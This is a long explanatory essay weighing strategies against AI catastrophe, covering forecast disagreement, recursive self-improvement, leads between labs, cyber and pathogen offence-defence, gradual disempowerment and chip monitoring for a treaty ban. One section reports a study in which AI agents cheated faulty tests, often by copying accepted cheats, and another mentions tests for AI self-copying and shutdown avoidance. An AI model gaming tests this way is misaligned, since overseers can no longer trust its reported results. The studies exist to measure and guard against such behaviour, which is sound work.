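People who know these arguments well still give very different estimates of the danger. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or its risks. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

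A difference that large can easily determine which strategy a person supports. But someone who moved from 0.12% to 20% might still oppose a treaty if they thought it would fail. They would find it much harder to keep supporting the spread of the strongest systems, unless they believed the owners could catch one another's failures.

The participants read each other's arguments, questioned one another and discussed the subject at length, but neither group moved substantially towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. This suggests that most of the disagreement is about things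 that a few years of evidence won't reveal, such as how systems much stronger than today's would behave. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is or which is right.

The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted a large fall in population or widespread misery as well as extinction, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So the sceptics see a substantial long-term risk from AI but mostly doubt that the worst will happen this century. Someone with that view can reasonably prefer to build up defences and institutions gradually instead of negotiating an emergency ban.

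The institute later checked the short-term predictions from a larger, related tournament it held in 2022 with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who worried most about extinction forecast the short term about as well as those who worried least.

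## How fast AI would improve and whether a lead would become permanent

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle how quickly AI would get from human level to far beyond it, or whether the first developer to get there could then shut out everyone else. People who say they have "short timelines" often conflate these three questions. Superintelligence could arrive in 2045 after a two-month jump, or in 2032 after five years of steady, visible progress in which ten companies stayed roughly even.

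### What each question changes

The arrival date of superintelligence mainly determines how much time people have to prepare. A treaty like MIRI's requires governments to agree on definitions, register chips and train inspectors. Buterin's d/acc requires companies to make air filters and hospitals to learn to produce vaccines. If superintelligence is three years away, neither will probably be finished, though a treaty would give people more time once it was in force. If it is thirty years away, a ban adopted now would deprive people of decades of useful AI, and people would have time to build defences. A later date therefore moderately favours distributed power.

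Both strategies depend on how quickly AI would go from matching the best researchers to far exceeding them. Distributed power needs rivals with systems of similar strength, or defences that improve about as fast as attacks. If the change took two months, competitors couldn't train an equal model in time and hospitals couldn't install new filters as a defence, so no balance of power could form. If it took ten years, governments could watch for warning signs and act on them, which weakens the case for an emergency ban. That argument would not persuade someone who thinks people would lose control of a superintelligence however slowly it arrived.

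A permanent lead would defeat distributed power even if AI improved slowly and obeyed its owner. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by how fast AI improves and by how many developers lead. In the scenario called "Big AI", machines still need human oversight, yet a few companies take over most of the market. But if followers always catch up within months, a ban would be harder to enforce, because a treaty would have to stop all of them.

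### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successor. The successor is better at this work, so the next model comes sooner or improves by more. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, compares the present stage to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines, according to Bao's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* (2026). Sekhon calls the full loop, in which a model redesigns itself without help, the central investment case for the industry's spending, and says today's technology is far from it.

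The loop runs away only if each round is shorter than the one before. Suppose AI's research ability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the last. Then *n* doublings take

$$T_n = 12\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

months. If *q* is 0.8, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the formula puts infinitely many into five years, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the loop down before then. If *q* is 1.1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, ten doublings take 16 years. A small difference in *q* separates an explosion from ordinary progress, and nobody has measured it well. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* discusses evidence that automation could shorten the doublings, and argues that it would speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment.

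People are one brake. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go. An AI that does half of the work instantly makes research only twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least 90% of the work. The bottleneck also moves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude models now write so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck.

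Limited compute would also slow AI progress, because researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. A government could limit the compute used for research without a treaty. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research.

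Freezing the number of chips would not stop progress by itself. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year. Better training methods multiplied that yearly gain by another three, and improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, multiplied it by roughly three again, for a total of more than thirtyfold a year. Without the growth in compute, a ninefold gain would remain, although researchers with fewer chips for experiments would presumably find improvements more slowly. Because progress could continue without more chips, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

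Superintelligence might also come from running many copies of a human-level AI. Xinzhiyuan's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI*, which starts with 1,000 copies and multiplies them by ten each year, reaching 100 million after five years. If the copies share what they learn and think 100 times as fast as people, the paper counts them as a superintelligence, even if no single copy is cleverer than a person. Copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, so 100 million of them could achieve much less than 100 million different experts. This route would be easier to see coming than a sudden discovery because it requires an enormous number of chips.

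### The evidence from 2026

AI companies disagree about how far AI has begun to drive its own development. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 35%. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

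Other measurements show Claude improving at the parts of research that used to need a person. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared Claude with its own researchers on difficult choices about what to do next in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is fast progress, but research requires many such choices in a row. If every mismatch were a mistake, and mistakes were independent, Claude would get five consecutive choices right only 11% of the time at the April rate.

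By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his remark alongside figures from the safety report. AI did most of the work on 91% of code changes in September, up from 44% in April, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

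Both of Google's accounts could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace, so AI could be a major factor in its progress even if that progress isn't accelerating. Google also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of AI researchers from that of extra chips. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measurement of the overall pace, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up.

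The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models from different companies. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. A single model ahead of the trend is weak evidence of acceleration, but it is consistent with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described. According to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), he wrote in September that progress had become noticeably faster since the summer, partly because AI was helping to build AI.

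The evidence suggests a real but modest speed-up at some companies, well short of tenfold, but it is a weaker guide to next year. According to a joint statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in his newsletter, the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research", and the effect on the pace is hard to predict. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up is twofold when 50% of the work is automated, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, so a company could truthfully report little acceleration shortly before its research speeds up greatly.

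### Forecasts and LeCun's objection

Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Bao reports that Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both expect recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

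The two sets of dates refer to different milestones, and an AI could automate AI research long before it could replace every lawyer and teacher. But anyone who expects automated research to cause runaway improvement in AI should expect the second milestone soon after the first. The panel's dates therefore suggest that its members doubt either that AI research will be automated by 2028 or that automating it would improve AI so quickly. People who work at AI companies know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but they also have a financial reason to believe in them.

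Kokotajlo relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can reliably complete alone. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR could then measure, so it is now hard to tell from its tests whether the trend is continuing.

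Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his early work on the methods behind modern AI and used to lead Meta's AI research, said at the VivaTech conference that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. He said they are still useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he attributes the industry's focus on them to a monoculture in which every laboratory hires the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying a different approach.

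In June 2026 LeCun compared banning superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. No jet aircraft flew until 1939, and a legislator in 1920 would not have known what to prohibit or how to make jet engines safe. If superintelligence needs an idea nobody has had yet, limits on today's training runs could hold back useful AI and fail to restrict the dangerous kind. This is a serious objection to MIRI's compute limits, since a new approach might need much less compute than language models.

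The jet engine comparison is weaker as an argument for waiting to regulate. Jet engines did not help design better jet engines, so their inventors had no reason to fear that a prototype would become far more powerful within months, and a bad one could not kill everyone. If LeCun is right about the design but another team finds the missing idea in 2028, governments would have very little time to write rules.

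Recent progress has also made some of LeCun's reasons out of date. In July 2025 he argued that language models lacked reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world, and that they spent a fixed amount of computation on every response, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Models now spend far more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Buterin cites as an example of AI's progress, would have been impossible without reasoning, and a model that works alone for 16 hours must be able to plan. Nor has a shortage of good data stalled AI by 2026, as the Centre for Future Generations supposed in its "Plateau" scenario. LeCun has largely kept his position. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's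 *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

LeCun has a better case on memory and the physical world. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, so developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at these tasks. A robot learning to repair a boiler gets slower and messier feedback, and AI systems still need much more data than people do to learn a new skill. Kokotajlo considers this inefficiency the likeliest remaining barrier, but argues that it matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. LeCun could be right about physical tasks and the feedback loop could still speed up, because it requires only skill at AI research.

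### A rival six months behind

Suppose two companies are doing the same research at the same pace, and one is six months behind. The company behind will always have roughly what the leader had six months earlier. The leader might win more customers, but it could hardly use such a lead to dominate the world.

Now suppose the leader automates its research and works ten times faster. The rival reaches the same point six months later and also speeds up tenfold. The table shows progress in months of work at the old pace, counted from the point where the leader sped up.

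| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The rival is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown from six months of ordinary progress to five years. That is like using the best models of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, against those of late 2026. The largest gap is the delay multiplied by the speed-up, so a rival one month behind would face a gap of only ten months. If the leader kept accelerating, the gap would continue to grow even after the rival also automated its research.

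Small delays therefore matter a lot to supporters of distributed power. The delay between the best public models is currently tiny. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the best of them, which are Chinese, were still some months behind in December 2026. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

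Even this may be too optimistic, because followers learn from the models that leaders release, as Chinese developers do from American ones. If a company automated its research and kept the results to itself, its rivals would lose that help just as the company pulled away, and the measured lag between public models wouldn't show how far behind they were.

A five-year gap in capability need not become a decisive lead. The leader would have about six months to turn better AI into power over others before its rival also sped up. Software can improve quickly, but weapons, robots and chip factories take time to build, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects slower progress wherever research needs expensive or lengthy experiments. A nuclear-armed rival would still have its weapons, and could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal the model. Stealing the weights would immediately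 close much of the gap if the thief had enough chips to run them. The lead is most likely to become permanent if the leader can prevent theft and can use its AI to disable rivals through computer networks, which requires no new factories.

Someone who expects a tenfold speed-up has good reason to give up on spreading power through ordinary competition. They might still prefer Plan A, which limits the speed-up and makes companies publish their methods, to a complete halt. The main reason for an emergency ban is weaker for someone who expects no acceleration, unless they also think control is impossible.

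A speed-up would also strain governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last hundred years of history happening ten times faster while people still think at their normal speed. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Under MIRI's draft, governments would update their chip lists every 90 days, and at ten times the old pace a covert project could do almost two and a half years of research between updates. The project would probably have too few chips to work that fast, but inspectors would have little room for error. The danger of a sudden jump is a reason to have a ban in force beforehand, since years' worth of AI progress could happen while governments negotiated.

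## What happens when many people hold powerful AI

The distributed-power strategy can work only if developers solve alignment, so that every AI does what its owner wants, and no company or country gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Even if both conditions hold, the strategy could fail if a few owners used their AI to attack everyone else. It could also fail even if every owner were peaceful, because competition might push people out of the work and decisions that give them influence.

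### When attack is cheaper than defence

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must spend to do harm compared with how much defenders must spend to prevent it. If a hospital has to spend $1 million to stop an attack that costs a criminal $1,000, the balance favours attack.

The number of holders matters too, as the number of developers does for loss of control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If one in a million would, the chance that at least one holder tries is 0.1% with a thousand holders, 63% with a million and above 99.99% with ten million. Even if defenders stop 99% of attempts, ten million holders leave about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. A bank can survive a successful hack, but defenders would have to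 stop every attack with a weapon that kills billions.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments would have ended up confiscating glass, including window panes.

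Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

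If the hypothesis is true, a few people can devastate an open society even if nearly everyone else in it is decent. Bostrom's general remedy includes very effective policing. To illustrate it, he describes a system in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks for others to discuss. An obvious one is that whoever ran the system would have the kind of power that Buterin wants nobody to have.

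The hypothesis is also not a very direct argument for banning superintelligence, because a model far short of superintelligence might help someone make a pathogen, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models in use. Someone who accepts the hypothesis has more reason to want tight control of particular dangerous abilities, whether or not governments also ban superintelligence.

Bostrom shares with Buterin's d/acc programme the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But he thinks this cannot provide lasting safety where destruction stays easier than protection even after both technologies mature. Whether destruction stays easier may depend on the kind of attack.

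### Cyberattacks and broken codes

Computer security is a fairly favourable case for defenders. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to every customer overnight. It can also search for flaws before it releases the program, when attackers can't yet study it.

But many organisations are slow to install security fixes. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell products that worried organisations might buy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the letter also described AI as giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

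Cryptography is harder to repair than ordinary software, because the flaw may be in the mathematics. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. A team that included researchers in Leiden designed it to resist future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

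In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to find a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement.

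Expert review is meant to find such flaws early, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so this was a success for defence. In the same project, Mythos took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. This result is less reassuring because, if AI finds possible flaws faster than people can check them, defenders will have a long queue of repairs, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

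On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not identify the affected systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and the companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027.

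This matters especially to supporters of distributed power, because people who don't want to trust a central authority often rely on cryptography instead. Ethereum uses elliptic-curve signatures to establish who owns what. Under Buterin's proposal for an emergency cut in compute, chips would need three valid signatures each week to keep running, so anyone who could forge the signatures could keep the chips on. Decentralised systems may also be slower to repair. A phone company can change the cryptography on all its phones with one update, but changing it on a decentralised network means persuading thousands of independent operators to switch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. No update can protect messages that an adversary has already copied, and the US National Security Agency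 warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later.

Both camps can find support in this episode. If models this capable had been public, criminals could have found the weaknesses as soon as defenders did, so keeping the models private gave defenders time. But it also left a few companies and governments with secret knowledge of how to attack systems that everyone else depends on. The time is also limited because, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had argued in July that AI had become good at code-breaking at almost the best possible moment, because the world was already replacing its older cryptography. His optimism depends on AI not breaking the replacements as well.

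### Engineered pathogens

Defences against disease take much longer to put in place. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give billions of injections. Fitting good air filters in most of the world's public buildings would take years. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days reaches 100 million in two months, so in the first weeks people would have only the defences they had already installed.

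How good those defences must be depends on the pathogen. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, then masks, filters and vaccines together have to block more than

$$1-\frac{1}{R}$$

of transmission for the outbreak to shrink. That is two thirds if *R* is 3 and 90% if *R* is 10. Defenders have to choose their equipment without knowing *R*.

Bostrom uses two imaginary cases to explain why this kind of attack worries him more than most. In both, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities probably survive. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects some group would destroy civilisation within a few years. Both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain biological weapons. AI advice would not remove all the practical difficulties of growing and releasing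 a pathogen, but even a small chance of such an attack is a problem for defenders, because they cannot learn from a first attack of that size.

Measures narrower than universal surveillance might reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people don't need their own synthesis machines. Relying on these companies would concentrate control of a useful technology, though far less than a worldwide police system would.

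### Published weights and the d/acc reply

Nobody can recall published weights. If a company discovers that its open model helps people make pathogens, it can release a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Testing before publication only partly reduces this risk, because better tools and further training can give an old model abilities it lacked when its developer tested it.

Supporters of d/acc can reply that withholding weights only delays the problem, since open-weight models are just months behind the best closed ones. If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, people need defences that work no matter who has the model.

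This is a good reply for computer security, where a few months' head start is enough to repair a lot of software, but a much weaker one for pathogens, where defences take years. Developers could wait only a short time before publishing models that are good at finding software flaws, and withhold models that are good at designing viruses until physical defences are ready, but one general model may be good at both.

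Someone who became convinced that small groups could soon make a civilisation-ending pathogen would have a strong reason to stop supporting unrestricted open weights, but could still support distributing filters, vaccines and political power widely. Proof that cheap defences could contain any engineered pathogen would remove one of the main objections to distributed AI, but would not make an uncontrollable superintelligence safe.

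### How competition could sideline people

Even if nobody attacks anyone, people might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over.

They first explain why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because the systems couldn't run without them. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most companies therefore have to employ people and sell things that people want.

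When many people have powerful AI, it becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, including management. A company that has people review every important decision is slower than one that lets AI decide. Suppose companies that keep people in charge grow by 5% a year and automated ones grow by 15%. If the two groups start out equal in size, the companies run by people have about 14% of the market after 20 years. These growth rates are invented, but they show how people could lose control of most of the economy even if half of all companies kept people in charge.

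As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what companies make. Governments start to collect taxes from AI profits and use automated police and soldiers, which don't refuse orders as human ones sometimes do, so politicians have less reason to keep the public content. Ideas have always needed human followers to survive, which has limited how harmful they could become. That limit weakens if AI systems create and spread most ideas.

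The changes also reinforce one another, because rich AI companies can lobby for looser rules and shape public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide how the world develops. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

Alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent this, since each AI may be doing what its owner asked. Spreading AI more widely might make the problem worse, because a thousand competing companies would find it harder than three to agree to keep people in charge, although the three might not want to. The problem resembles one of Bostrom's other vulnerabilities, in which many people each gain a little from an action that is disastrous when they all take it.

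A ban would help only if it kept AI from becoming able to replace most workers. MIRI's training limits might do that for a time. Plan A would not, since it allows expert-level AIs, but it would pay people a share of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution shifts the problem to the state, because citizens who live on its payments, and whose taxes it no longer needs, have little influence over it.

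This argument rests mostly on incentives, and there is little direct evidence so far that the whole process has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, which could give some warning.

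### The intelligence curse and the case for ownership

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this argument to states by comparing AI to oil. Most rich governments have a financial reason to build schools and protect property, because educated and secure citizens pay more tax. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has less reason to. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does, because AI does not run out and could eventually do nearly all the work of the economy, army and bureaucracy.

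Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from their resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and that Oman's rulers spent money on the public partly because they feared revolt, a threat that AI surveillance could greatly reduce. They also cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. This evidence suggests that much depends on how good a country's institutions are before AI provides most of its revenue.

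Drago and Laine's remedy is a version of distributed power. They want to harden the world against AI catastrophes, strengthen democratic institutions, and eventually align AI directly to individual users so that everyone has some control in the AI economy. They hope that people who own AI will keep their bargaining power. If citizens owned the AIs that did most of the work, a government would still depend on taxing those citizens, who could threaten to withhold their AIs' work.

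Whether distributing AI protects people's incomes depends largely on what they own. If everyone can run the same open-weight model, competition will push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computing, and a copy will earn its owner very little. Drago and Laine expect compute, energy, land and robots to stay valuable, so spreading ownership of those would protect incomes better than publishing weights. Owners would also need some protection from confiscation, because a government can seize a data centre jointly owned by a million citizens much more easily than it can force a million engineers to do good work.

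Owning AI would protect people from poverty better than from the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. AIs may do work too fast and complicated for owners to supervise, so owners might collect the profits while understanding little about how their AIs earned them. There is good reason to distribute power, including compute, if owners could still steer their AIs. But if competition would force owners to stop steering, a collective limit on how companies and governments use AI would be needed, and a ban on superintelligence alone would not provide one.

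### Whether many AIs would check one another

AI systems will sometimes misbehave, and supporters of distributed power hope that other systems will catch them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested how AI agents react to one another's cheating. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

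Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' work, which usually labelled passing code "accepted".

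| Situation (gpt-5.6-luna) | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| Team with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| Cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Network of 256, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

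The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they had no warning, 12 if they had one and 2 if they had two. In another experiment, where the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

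These were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The behaviour also depended heavily on the task. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often AIs would copy one another in a bank or an army. Given these results, though, it is still risky to assume that a model which behaves well alone will behave well in a group. A market could reward rule-breaking much as the record did, if one company's AI made money by breaking a rule and its competitors' AIs could see this.

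Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no company's models are reliably more honest than the others'. This is a reason to want several developers who train their models differently. Agents with the same training can sometimes correct one another too. When Anthropic's agents worked on HAWK, one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second pursued it and persuaded the first. But companies that run the same few open-weight models share those models' faults, however widely ownership is spread.

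## Whether violations of a ban could be detected

A treaty ban would rely on governments, rather than AI systems, to police one another. Nobody can see a training run from outside, so inspectors would look for the chips, electricity, buildings, staff and algorithms it needs. All but the algorithms are hard to hide on a large scale, and as algorithms improve, a developer needs less of everything else.

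### Finding the chips

Monitoring would start with chip production, which is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in them, and two or three firms dominate the specialized memory they use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that a secret copy of this supply chain would be very hard to build. They cite a 1987 missile treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors watch factory gates for thirteen years and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left. They concede that China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would have more than one supply chain to monitor.

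Governments would look for chips already in use by starting from sales records and then searching for the buildings that house them. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a site that size. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Small clusters are much harder to find this way because they draw less power and give off less heat.

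| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the $10^{24}$ limit | Planned deadline for registering it | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
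| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

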